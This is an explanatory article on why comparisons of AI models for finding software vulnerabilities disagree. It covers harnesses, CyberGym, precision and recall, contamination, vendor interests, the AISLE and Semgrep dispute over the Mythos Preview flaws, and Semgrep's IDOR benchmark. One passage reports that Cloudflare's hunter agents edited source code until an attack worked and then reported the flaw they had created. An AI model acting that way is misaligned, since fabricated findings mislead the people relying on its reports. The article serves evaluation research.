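# Why security vendors' comparisons of AI models for finding software vulnerabilities disagree

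## What a comparison of models for finding vulnerabilities measures

Security companies, universities and AI developers publish tests of how well large language models find security flaws in software, and these tests often rank the same models differently. In August 2026, Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results …* ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first of eleven entries and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, near the bottom. In October, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026), a study from the investment firm Georgian, ranked GLM-5.3 first of 24 entries by confirmed security flaws and Opus 5 eleventh.

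### Finding a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a defect in software that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple one in Lunary, a platform for developers of AI applications. Any user could delete another user's project, because the code never checked whether the person asking had the right to delete it. This is an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR, a flaw in which software reveals or changes a record without checking who is asking. The repair added one condition to one line. In a memory-safety flaw, by contrast, a program, usually written in C or C++, reads or writes outside the memory that belongs to a piece of data, often because an input file has a structure the programmer did not expect.

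Finding either kind takes several steps. Someone has to choose where in the code to look, spot the flaw, check that an attacker could reach and misuse it, and prove it with a working test, usually called a proof of concept. Large automated systems divide the work similarly. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system in which some copies of a model map the software, others hunt for one class of attack each, and a separate validator tries to disprove the hunters' findings. A confirmed finding must come with a test that runs against the untouched code. Cloudflare requires this because its hunters sometimes edited the source code until an attack worked, then reported the flaw they had just made. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) outlines a similar sequence of scouts, analysts and validation, which confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel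 in one run.

A model can be good at one of these steps and poor at another. According to Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026), models are good at judging whether a given endpoint (an address where a web application accepts requests) is open to attack, but miss up to 90% of endpoints when they have to find them unaided. Semgrep has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells software that finds endpoints, but academic evidence leans the same way. In *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 82.3% of flaws when given a proof of each flaw and the log of the resulting crash. It succeeded in 19.2% of tasks when it got only the code and had to find, prove and repair a flaw itself. A test that points to the faulty code therefore removes much of the difficulty.

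### Model, harness and scaffolding

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it needs a harness to search a code base. The harness includes the prompt, the tools for reading files and running commands, the loop that keeps the model working, and the limits on its spending. The term "scaffolding" is best reserved for the part of the harness that does some of the security work, such as listing every endpoint or re-checking each finding. A prompt-only test gives the model the code, basic tools and instructions, without scaffolding.

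Writers on the subject use "scaffold" and "harness" loosely. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, call the open-source coding agent OpenHands a "scaffold", while Shi and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, call it a "harness". Semgrep uses both words for its own product in one short paragraph. So the common claim that scaffolding matters more than the model may refer to specialised security analysis or just to a better way of searching files.

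The way a harness searches files can by itself make a large difference to a model's results. Shi and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same 615 tasks in two general-purpose harnesses, with the same limits of $10 and 90 minutes per task. The model produced a working proof of some flaw in 18.1% of tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code and 9.3% in OpenHands. In their logs, Claude Code searched for the relevant lines, while OpenHands tended to load entire files into the model's working memory. That may explain the gap, because it left the OpenHands runs less room to explore before they hit a limit.

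A test scores a configuration, which is one model paired with one harness and one set of settings. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran OpenAI's GPT models in OpenAI's Codex, the Claude models in Anthropic's agent software and most of the others in a minimal program called mini-SWE-agent. They warn that differences between entries can come from the model, the harness or the settings.

The configuration also includes the spending limit, or token budget. Developers charge by the token, which is a fragment of text. With $10 per task, Opus 4.5 finished the whole sequence in 19.2% of the tasks that Shi and colleagues set, behind GPT-5.2-Codex at 20.7% and Gemini 3 Pro at 22.6%. The cap stopped more than half of Opus's runs early because Opus cost more per token. Without the cap, Opus reached 34.1%, but the team lifted the cap only for Opus, so this result does not show that it was the better model. The $10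 result is more relevant to a company with a fixed security budget, while the uncapped result is more relevant to a government worried about a well-funded attacker.

### What the model receives, and what counts as success

The narrowest tests give a model one function, a self-contained block of code, to classify as vulnerable or not. PrimeVul, a collection of about 7,000 flaws, uses this format. Other tests supply one file or a whole repository, which contains all of a project's source code. Tests on small samples are inexpensive to run and easy to mark, but they don't measure whether a model can find the vulnerable code in a larger project. Small samples can also leave out context needed to judge the code. For example, a function with no access check is harmless if every function that calls it has already made the check.

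Some tests use a running application instead. For BountyBench, Zhang and colleagues set up 25 real systems with their servers and databases, so that a model could log in as one user and try to delete another user's project. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated in November 2026, tests models on 100 web applications from the outside, without the source code. The best configuration solved 22. Tests of whether models *write* secure code measure a different skill, since a model may avoid a mistake in its own code and still miss it in someone else's.

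Tests also differ in whether anyone knows the answers beforehand. In many, testers score the findings against a ground truth, which is a list of real flaws. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) used 275 possible IDORs in four code bases, of which human reviewers had judged 144 to be real. Such a list lets testers count what a model missed, but real software also contains flaws that nobody has listed. When Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, it found, proved and repaired some flaw in 65.9% of tasks, but its repair also fixed the listed flaw in only 22.2%, so a test that credited only the listed flaw would have missed about two thirds of those successes.

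The alternative is open discovery, in which models search code whose flaws nobody has catalogued and reviewers judge the models' findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde did this with an open-source code base in production use and confirmed 265 distinct security flaws across all their configurations, but nobody knows how many remain. Cloudflare refuses to estimate the share of flaws its system misses because, it says, any such figure is "entirely speculative" without a full list. Instead, it checks whether repeated runs keep finding new flaws, and they do. A single run of its early version found only about half of what several runs found together, which is a problem for any ranking based on one run per model.

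The testers must then decide whether each report is right. They can have a program or a second model match reports against the labels in the list, which is quick, but the result depends on how close a match has to be. They can have people review each report, which is slow, and the reviewers may disagree. Or they can run the proof.

### CyberGym, a test that runs the proof

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built CyberGym from 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects. The flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests programs with random inputs. For each flaw, the team prepared two copies of the program, one from just before the repair and one from just after, and compiled both with sanitizers, which are checks that crash a program when it misuses memory. The model must produce an input that crashes the unrepaired copy but not the repaired one. These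 two conditions tie the crash to that flaw, and the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

This rigour limits the range of flaws that CyberGym can test. It covers memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects, and a missing access check like Lunary's does not trigger a sanitizer. On the day that Semgrep placed GLM-5.3 near the bottom at finding IDORs, Z.ai announced that the model led on CyberGym. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of flaw.

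Scores also depend on how much help the model gets. CyberGym has four levels of help. At level 0, the model receives only the code. Level 1, the main setting, adds a short description of the flaw, often with its rough location and cause. Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed, and level 3 adds the fix. GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, reproduced about 9% of the flaws at level 1 and 3.5% at level 0. A headline CyberGym score therefore usually measures how well a model reproduces flaws that someone has already described, which is useful to know but different from how well it discovers new ones.

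A test this strict rejects some proofs that reveal real flaws. In 759 cases, a model's proof counted as a failure because it crashed the repaired copy too. Thirty-five of those proofs also crashed the newest version of the software, and the team traced several of them to previously unreported flaws.

CyberGym has become much less useful for distinguishing the best models. The top score in the 2025 paper was 22.0%. Notes on Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview list 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. In November 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 described scores above 80% as commonplace on such leaderboards in *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始*. When scores are near the maximum, a large difference in ability may appear as a few points. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* gives this as one reason observers underrated the gap between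 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Precision, recall and false alarms

A true positive is a report of a real flaw, and a false positive is a report of a flaw that is not there. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. Recall is the share of the real flaws in the ground truth that the model reported. Suppose a code base has 20 real flaws and a model reports 10 flaws, 7 of which are real. Its precision is 7/10, or 70%, and its recall is 7/20, or 35%.

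Many tests merge the two into a single score called F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 2 × 0.70 × 0.35 / 1.05, or about 47%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot get a high F1 by reporting only one near-certain finding or by flagging everything.

Suppose a second model files 30 reports on the same code and 14 are right. Its precision is 47%, but its recall is 70% and its F1 is 56%, so it ranks above the first model on F1. Its users have 16 false alarms to read instead of 3. Whether they are better off depends on how much time false alarms take and how much harm missed flaws do, but F1 always weights precision and recall equally. F3, a variant that weights recall much more heavily, would widen the second model's lead, giving it 67% to the first model's 37%.

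The false-positive rate is the share of safe code samples that a model wrongly flags. If the first model's code base also contained 100 safe functions, and each of its 3 false alarms flagged a different one, its false-positive rate would be 3%, although 30% of its reports were wrong. A vendor could accurately advertise either figure.

In open discovery nobody can count the safe places in the code, so no false-positive rate exists. Galea Curmi and Wilde publish a false-report rate, the share of reported flaws that they could not confirm as real:

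false-report rate = (wrong + uncertain + blocked) / all reports

A report is "blocked" if something prevented a proof. Some uncertain and blocked reports may describe real flaws, which would make a model look worse than it is. On the other hand, each model first reviewed its own findings and dropped the ones it no longer believed, which removed many errors before the rate was calculated. Testers disagree about such choices, and a false-alarm rate means little unless the reader knows which ones were made.

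### Contamination

Most tests draw on published flaws, and a model may have seen those flaws, or the answers, during training. Because of this contamination, a test can measure memory instead of skill. The usual check compares a model's success rate on flaws that became public before its training data ended with its rate on later ones. Wang and colleagues found almost no difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (11.9% before and 12.5% after), but a drop for GPT-4.1 (9.7% to 5.6%). Shi and colleagues found a small drop for Opus 4.5 (19.4% to 18.8%) and a larger one for GPT-5.2 (21.7% to 13.0%).

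None of these differences is statistically significant, and both teams concluded that memory matters little. That conclusion is a little too strong. The later groups are small (GPT-4.1 solved 8 of 142), and samples of this size would often fail to confirm a fall of about two fifths, which is what two OpenAI models showed.

Another check is to alter the problem. Collinear AI, which launched a flaw-repair test in September 2026, took a published flaw and added a new route to the same weakness. Three of four leading coding agents closed the published routes but missed the new one.

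Testers can also keep the flaws secret. When the models searched Georgian's code base, the code was public but its flaws were not. BB Arena keeps its applications private. When the flaws are secret, outsiders cannot check the answers and have to trust the publisher.

### Who publishes the tests

Most publishers of these comparisons have something to sell. Semgrep sells code-scanning software, including Semgrep Multimodal, which wraps a language model in Semgrep's own analysis, and it acknowledges an "obvious interest" in that product's results. Cloudflare sells network and security services. BB Arena's publisher also offers practice applications for training AI models. Georgian invests in companies and does not sell a scanner. AI developers quote test results when they launch a model, and some compete directly with the security firms. OpenAI offers the scanning agent from *Introducing Aardvark*,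 now called Codex Security, and Anthropic offers Claude Security. University teams have no scanner to promote, but they gain standing when developers adopt their benchmarks, as the makers of Claude, Kimi and GLM have adopted CyberGym. Governments also run tests.

Publishers' own products tend to finish first in these comparisons, although a commercial interest does not make a result wrong. Semgrep Multimodal came first in Semgrep's June 2026 comparison. That same month, Hasan disclosed in *We benchmarked 24 SAST tools on ~700 real vulnerabilities* that the team behind the test had entered its own scanner, Kolega Enterprise. It ranked first with 95% recall, followed by GPT-5.5 with 58%, while Semgrep's scanner found 19%. Hasan published the whole test so that anyone who doubts the ranking can rerun it.

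## AISLE and Semgrep on the flaws that Claude Mythos found

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that it gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. More than 99% were still unpatched, so outsiders could examine only a few. Two of these, in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD, became the test case for whether cheaper models could have done the same. Within two days the security company AISLE said that they largely could have, but Semgrep said on 17 April that they could not.

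### The two flaws and how Anthropic found them

In FreeBSD, the code that checks the credentials of remote users of a file-sharing service copied network data into a block of memory without checking that it would fit. This flaw was 17 years old. In OpenBSD, a 27-year-old flaw was in the code that tracks which parts of a transmission have arrived. The code did not check the start of a reported range, and it also used a comparison that gave wrong answers for numbers very far apart. Together, these faults made it possible to crash the machine. Carlini and colleagues call the FreeBSD flaw "relatively straightforward" and the OpenBSD flaw "quite subtle", and most of the later tests support these descriptions.

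Anthropic's harness was simple. The company ran Mythos Preview inside Claude Code, in a container that held the program and its source code, and gave it a short prompt to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies of the model then examined one file each, and could run the program to check suspected flaws. A final copy reviewed each report and dropped the trivial ones.

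Searching OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000, and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. They do not say in how many of the thousand runs the model read the right file but missed the flaw. Without that number, outside tests can't show how far another model falls short of Mythos Preview.

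### What each company tested

AISLE sells a system that finds, checks and repairs vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, the company's founder and chief scientist, described extracting the flawed functions from FreeBSD and OpenBSD and giving them to eight models, most of them small or open-weight. Each model got one call, with no tools and no access to other code. All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. On the OpenBSD flaw, the models' grades ranged from A+ to F. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw, and Kimi K2 came close with an A-. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity correctly, called the OpenBSD code robust.

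AISLE's prompts helped the models. For the FreeBSD flaw, AISLE told them that the function handled credentials from the network and that the length field came from the packet. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt advised them to consider how the comparisons behave when sequence numbers wrap around, which is a large part of the answer. *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a former penetration tester, quotes this hint in full. Fort acknowledged the hints and wrote that the results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

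*Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes Semgrep's test of five models on two flaws. Only one of the models, DeepSeek R1, had also been in AISLE's test. Semgrep first gave each model the whole file that contained the flaw, then the flawed function alone, and ran each model eight times at each level. It asked the model to find the vulnerability and gave no hint about its nature. Semgrep's main conclusion was that none of the five models found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints".

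| | Fort, for AISLE | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| Code shown | The flawed function | The whole file, then the flawed function |
| Help in the prompt | Where the data comes from (FreeBSD); a hint about number wraparound (OpenBSD) | None beyond saying that there is a vulnerability |
| Models | Eight, mostly small or open-weight | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3.6-plus |
| Runs per model | One, then three in a later check | Eight at each level |
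| Full marks, FreeBSD | Spotting that the data can overflow the memory block | Naming the function as the main finding, plus the exact limit or size of the overflow |
| Full marks, OpenBSD | A+ for the complete explanation, lower grades for parts of it | All three parts of the flaw, in the main finding |

AISLE and Semgrep disagree partly because they graded answers about the FreeBSD flaw differently. Semgrep gave full marks only to answers with a number that depends on a 400-byte limit, which FreeBSD sets elsewhere in its code. AISLE's prompt supplied that limit. None of Semgrep's 40 runs on the isolated function earned full marks, but Semgrep writes that all three of the leading commercial models identified "the nature of the bug", which is a pass by AISLE's standard.

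### The function and the file

Semgrep's run-by-run tables show how much the amount of code mattered. The figures below count the runs, out of eight, in which a model named the flawed function as its main finding.

| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
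| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

Across both flaws, the models succeeded in 3 of 80 runs on whole files and 67 of 80 on single functions. This count is generous, since a model that sees only one function has little else to name. Explaining the OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only 3 of 40 runs gave a complete and correct explanation, one each from Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.6-plus and DeepSeek R1, and most of the others gave two of the three parts. Still, the function-level results look much more like AISLE's than the two headlines suggest. These tables do not support the Effective Altruism Forum post's claim that models "mostly failed" even when Semgrep pointed out the function.

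DeepSeek R1 allows the most direct comparison, although the two companies may have used different versions of it. In AISLE's tests, it found the FreeBSD flaw in all four runs on the isolated function. Semgrep's written summary reports that it failed all eight times, with five misses and three empty replies, but those figures are for the whole file. In Semgrep's run-by-run table for the function, the model named the right function in four runs, reported a different problem in one and returned empty replies in three. (Semgrep's table of totals can't confirm this, because its row for DeepSeek adds up to only seven runs.) So when DeepSeek R1 answered at all, it was right four times out of five. An empty reply is a failure for a customer, but it may come from the connection or the harness, so it is weak evidence of whether the model can recognise the flaw.

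On OpenBSD, DeepSeek R1 did better in Semgrep's test than in AISLE's, even though AISLE gave it the hint. AISLE graded the model's single answer B- because the answer dismissed the possibility of wraparound. All eight answers from Semgrep's runs identified the missing check, and two listed all three parts of the flaw, but one of those two then concluded that the code was safe. AISLE's first test ran each model only once, which is too few runs to show how well a model performs when its answers vary this much.

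The file-level tests of unaided models broadly agree with Semgrep's results. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the files containing six flaws that Mythos Preview had found or probably found. The models had tools for reading source code but no hints, and each had three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 found the target flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. The two researchers work at University College London and do not appear to sell a scanner. Two of their three models were newer than those Semgrep tested.

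They attribute the misses to models settling early on another plausible flaw in the same file. Semgrep's results fit this. In seven of eight runs on the whole FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 reached the right function only after naming something else. Semgrep graded these runs as secondary findings, which rank above a miss but below naming the function as the main finding. Qwen 3.6-plus got the same grade in seven of its eight runs on the whole OpenBSD file.

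Some of the "misses" may also have been real flaws. Semgrep counted any other function as wrong and does not mention in its post checking whether those findings were genuine. AISLE later reported another bug in the same part of FreeBSD, and the maintainer confirmed it. One of David and Gervais's findings missed its target but matched another Mythos-linked flaw, and they counted it separately.

Eight failures also don't establish that a model is incapable. A model that finds a flaw in one attempt out of 20 will miss it eight times in a row about two thirds of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Anthropic made about a thousand attempts on OpenBSD, and its agents could run the software. Semgrep's result is good evidence that the five models don't find these flaws reliably when given a whole file and a few attempts. It is weak evidence that Mythos Preview would have done better under the same conditions,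 because neither Semgrep nor AISLE tested Mythos Preview.

### The repaired function

In their first tests of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, both companies showed the models only the flawed code, not the repaired versions. A model that called every function vulnerable would have caught every flaw in such a test. Soon after AISLE published, Chase Brower, a reader, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function and found that the model still reported a vulnerability.

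Fort called this "a very fair test" and on 9 April added a check of his own. He gave the flawed and the repaired function to the same group of models, three times each. Every completed run on the flawed code found the flaw. On the repaired code, the correct answer was that the function was now safe:

| Model | Flawed function flagged | Repaired function correctly called safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
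| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |

The usual wrong argument was that the length could be negative and so pass the new check. FreeBSD stores the length as an unsigned integer, which cannot be negative.

One measure of how well a model tells the two versions apart is the share of flawed samples it flagged minus the share of repaired samples it flagged. GPT-OSS-120b scores 1, Qwen3 32B two thirds and Codestral one third. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 score zero, as would a program that labels every sample "vulnerable". For those three models, the original eight-out-of-eight result carries almost no information about this function. They may have understood the flaw, and several explained it accurately, but they gave the same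 verdict on the repaired code.

False alarms matter more as the amount of code grows. Across all the models, 13 of 19 runs wrongly flagged the repaired function. At that rate, a model checking 1,000 functions, one of them flawed, would file nearly 700 reports to find the one flaw, and a maintainer would give up before reaching it. The true figure would probably be lower, because a freshly repaired function looks more like a flawed one than ordinary safe code does. CyberGym guards against false alarms by requiring that a proof fail on the repaired copy, and some newer academic benchmarks score each flaw together with its repair.

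GPT-OSS-120b's perfect score also warrants some caution, because a model guessing at random would get all three repaired samples right one time in eight, and AISLE tested seven models. GPT-OSS-120b also failed AISLE's other test of safe code, a short web program that appears to pass a user's input to a database but actually discards it. GPT-OSS-20b passed that test, although it had flagged the repaired FreeBSD function every time. Fort takes such reversals as evidence that no model is best at every security task, and his data support him on this point.

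In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows how often Mythos Preview flagged code wrongly. (The Effective Altruism Forum post notes that Schneier advises AISLE.) Carlini and colleagues report that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but that figure measures only severity ratings, and the reports had already passed the model's own review. For memory-safety flaws, a sanitizer confirms the crash, which is a strong safeguard against false positives, and they say they met none in the video library FFmpeg. One outside count comes from the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to Epoch AI, a Mythos Preview scan of curl produced one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives. Fort later wrote that AISLE's own system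 then found six more vulnerabilities in curl that Mythos Preview had missed. However, that was AISLE's full commercial system, and the small models in his April test may have had no part in the result.

### Whether a system can isolate the code

Fort's main reply to his critics is that a well-designed system isolates the relevant code itself. Software can divide the code, add context and select what to examine before a model is asked about a function, and he argues that Anthropic's own harness did something similar when it ranked the files. If so, the function-level test fairly represents one stage of a working system. Semgrep reached a similar conclusion from its own results and recommended that users let conventional software select the places worth examining before a model looks at them, and both AISLE and Semgrep sell software that does this.

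AISLE was the first to test this argument. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, it released a scanner that goes through every file in a project. Fort describes its three stages in *System Over Model*. A model writes a short security briefing on the file, a second call uses the briefing to look for flaws, and several rounds of review try to remove false alarms. AISLE ran six models three times each on the whole 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, and three times each on the repaired version. GPT-OSS-120b and GPT-5.4 were right every time. GPT-OSS-20b, which had called the repaired function vulnerable in all three earlier runs, correctly passed it in all three, but missed the real flaw once. Qwen3 32B found the flaw only once. The review rounds therefore appear to have removed many of the false alarms without any change of model, though they also appear to have caused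 a few missed flaws.

The scanner's instructions favoured this kind of flaw because AISLE had written them around common memory errors in C and C++, including missing length checks. AISLE ran the scanner on all of the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, and hundreds of findings survived the review. AISLE ranked them by confidence and used coding assistants to help examine the top 30 to 40, some of which were real, previously unreported bugs. All the work for the post, on both kernels and all six models, cost under $100. The results are impressive for the price, but AISLE does not say how many of the surviving findings were false.

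Part of that answer comes from *System Over Model, Tested*, in which a security researcher who writes as clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models small enough for a single consumer graphics card. Both models seemed to miss the flaw. Gemma 4 31B cited a length check that was not in the code and described the overflow as a minor rounding problem. (Semgrep gave partial credit for answers that named the same rounding step, so its "partial" grade may cover some similar mistakes.) GPT-OSS-20b did report the flaw, but only one of three review rounds accepted the report, and the scanner dropped it.

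Clearbluejar then repeated the scan of the flawed file. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further attempts, and the finding from GPT-OSS-20b survived review in 11 of 14. The first run with Gemma had been a fluke, and a conclusion about the model based on that run alone would have been wrong.

Most of the findings were still false alarms. The scanner had passed 30 of Gemma's findings as valid, but when Clearbluejar checked them against the source code, only one was a real defect, a precision of about 3%. That defect was unrelated to the flaw from Anthropic's announcement. Clearbluejar then added a stage in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw. This cut the list from 30 to 5, and a similar list from GPT-OSS-20b from 21 to 4. Clearbluejar reports that the FreeBSD flaw survived this filter, but Gemma had missed that flaw in the run that produced the 30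 findings. Clearbluejar had to give it to the filter separately, and it passed five times out of five. Each stage worked, but the post does not show a single run that starts with 50 files and ends with a short list containing the flaw. Clearbluejar also built the filter knowing which finding it had to keep.

For the FreeBSD flaw, these results favour Fort's reply. A crude system can get a cheap model to examine the vulnerable function by running the model on every function, and extra checking can make the list of reports short enough to read.

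The OpenBSD flaw is a harder test, and AISLE has not reported finding it with the scanner. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* is the most useful replication here because it used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two of the models that had done badly when Semgrep gave them whole files. Vidoc, which also sells a security product, had each model, rather than a person, decide how to divide the file, then started a separate agent for each piece (42 for the FreeBSD file). Opus 4.6 found both flaws in all three runs. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw three times but never found the OpenBSD flaw. Opus had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's runs on the same file, so dividing the work seems to have made the difference, although Vidoc also used a different harness and graded its own results. Vidoc does not report how many false alarms the other pieces produced.

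Niels Provos added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998. His *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* describes an automated workflow that keeps a written journal of the investigation and sends specialised agents to follow up each idea. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model than Opus, the workflow identified the flaw by reading the code but could not confirm it by running anything. Provos did that afterwards with Opus 4.6 and "some manual steering". This was a single early trial on code he knew to be flawed, so it shows that Sonnet 4.6 can find the flaw but not how often it would. Despite the title's "any model", a small version of Qwen 3.5 could not run the workflow at all, and Provos concludes that the quality of the model still matters.

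The successes at finding the subtle flaw without hints, in more code than a single function, come from Anthropic's commercial models working inside a system that divided or directed the work. The small models that made AISLE's first post famous have so far found it only when given the function itself and a hint in the prompt. To learn whether Mythos Preview is much better than Anthropic's commercial models at finding such flaws, someone would have to test both in the same harness, with the same budget, and count false alarms. Cloudflare, which had access to Mythos Preview, ran other leading models through the same harness and says they found "a fair number" of the same bugs, but gives no figure.

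## Semgrep's benchmark of missing access checks, June to August 2026

AISLE and Semgrep used different models, prompts and amounts of code, so their disagreement is not surprising. Semgrep's regular benchmark allows a stricter comparison because, throughout the summer of 2026, the company tested models on one type of flaw, the insecure direct object reference (IDOR), in the same four open-source code bases. Scores still moved by ten points or more from one post to the next, and several models changed rank.

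### A missing check, and the 2025 test

The Python code below is adapted from Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025). It handles requests to view an invoice.

```python
@app.route("/invoice/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(invoice_id):
    invoice = Invoice.query.get_or_404(invoice_id)
    return jsonify(invoice.to_dict())
```

The second line makes sure that the visitor has logged in. The fourth fetches the invoice whose number appears in the web address, and the fifth sends it back. Nothing checks whose invoice it is, so any customer with an account can read another customer's invoice by changing the number. Two more lines, placed before the last one, fix the flaw:

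```python
    if invoice.owner_id != current_user.id:
        abort(403)
```

Conventional scanners struggle with this because the first version is missing a check but contains no dangerous operation to search for. Whether the first version is vulnerable also depends on facts outside the function. It would be fine if the invoices were meant to be public, if the code that fetches them already checked the owner, or if a configuration file applied a check to every page.

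Semgrep's first published test of coding agents on such flaws dates from September 2025. For Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), researchers ran Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini, on 11 Python web applications. They asked for six types of flaw, one type at a time, and reviewed all 445 reports by hand. Claude Code found 46 real flaws and Codex found 21. Of Claude Code's reports, 14% were right, compared with 18% of Codex's. (Semgrep calls these figures "true positive rates", but they are precision.)

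Which agent did better therefore depends on whether finding more flaws matters more than raising fewer false alarms, and on the type of flaw. Claude Code was right in 13 of its 59 IDOR reports, while Codex made only five, all wrong. For path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, Codex was right in 8 of 17 reports and Claude Code in 5 of 36.

The comparison used one run of each agent, but the researchers also repeated the IDOR search three times on three of the applications. On one application, identical runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. The researchers suspected that the agents lost details when they summarised earlier reading to free up working memory, but did not test this.

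In many of the false alarms, Claude Code reported a missing check that existed somewhere else. Semgrep's follow-up post on IDORs sorted the reports by where the application kept its access checks. Claude Code was right in 11 of 16 reports when there was no check at all, and in 3 of 6 when all the relevant logic was in one function or file. It was wrong in all 37 reports where the checks were spread over several files or the web framework applied them automatically.

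### A better prompt and a smaller lead

The 2025 test could not measure recall, because nobody had a full list of the flaws in those applications. By June 2026 Semgrep was scoring models against a list that its researchers had compiled. It had also written a much more helpful prompt, which explained what an IDOR looks like, what to skip and how to search. Semgrep published these results on 12 June:

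| Configuration | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompt only | 71.4% | 12.6% | 21.4% | $0.77 |
| GPT-5.5, prompt only | 68.8% | 9.2% | 16.3% | $0.68 |
| Claude Security (Opus 4.8) | 63.6% | 12.2% | 20.4% | $72.55 |
| Semgrep Multimodal (Opus 4.8) | 69.4% | 43.5% | 53.5% | $0.62 |

About 70% of reports were correct, compared with 22% of Claude Code's IDOR reports in 2025. The models, prompt and code had all changed, so the results can't show which change helped most. The main weakness was now recall. Opus 4.8 missed seven of every eight known flaws when given only a prompt.

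Semgrep Multimodal, the company's own pipeline, had 3.5 times the recall of the same model given only a prompt, down from seven or eight times in earlier rounds. Semgrep attributes the drop to a better prompt for the unaided models, which roughly doubled their recall. This means about half of the earlier advantage came from a weak prompt, and a rival with more reason to improve the prompt might narrow the gap further.

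Semgrep put the cost of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, at $72.55 per flaw, more than 100 times the pipeline's cost with the same model. The percentages are consistent with 14 flaws found, which would put the whole scan at about $1,000. Semgrep noted in August that a later Claude Security scan was looking for many types of vulnerability. If the June scan did the same, Semgrep divided the cost of a broad search by the number of IDORs alone. The figure would still matter to a buyer who wanted only IDORs, but it would greatly overstate what Claude Security costs per flaw of any type.

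### Two models that changed places

Ten days later, Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) ranked ten configurations by F1. The post drew attention because GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, came third, behind two versions of Semgrep's pipeline. The order of two better-known models is more informative:

| Model | F1, prompt only | F1, inside Semgrep Multimodal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 53% |
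| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 61% |

Opus 4.8 scored eight points higher than the other model with only a prompt but eight points lower inside the pipeline, so the better choice depends on how the model will be used.

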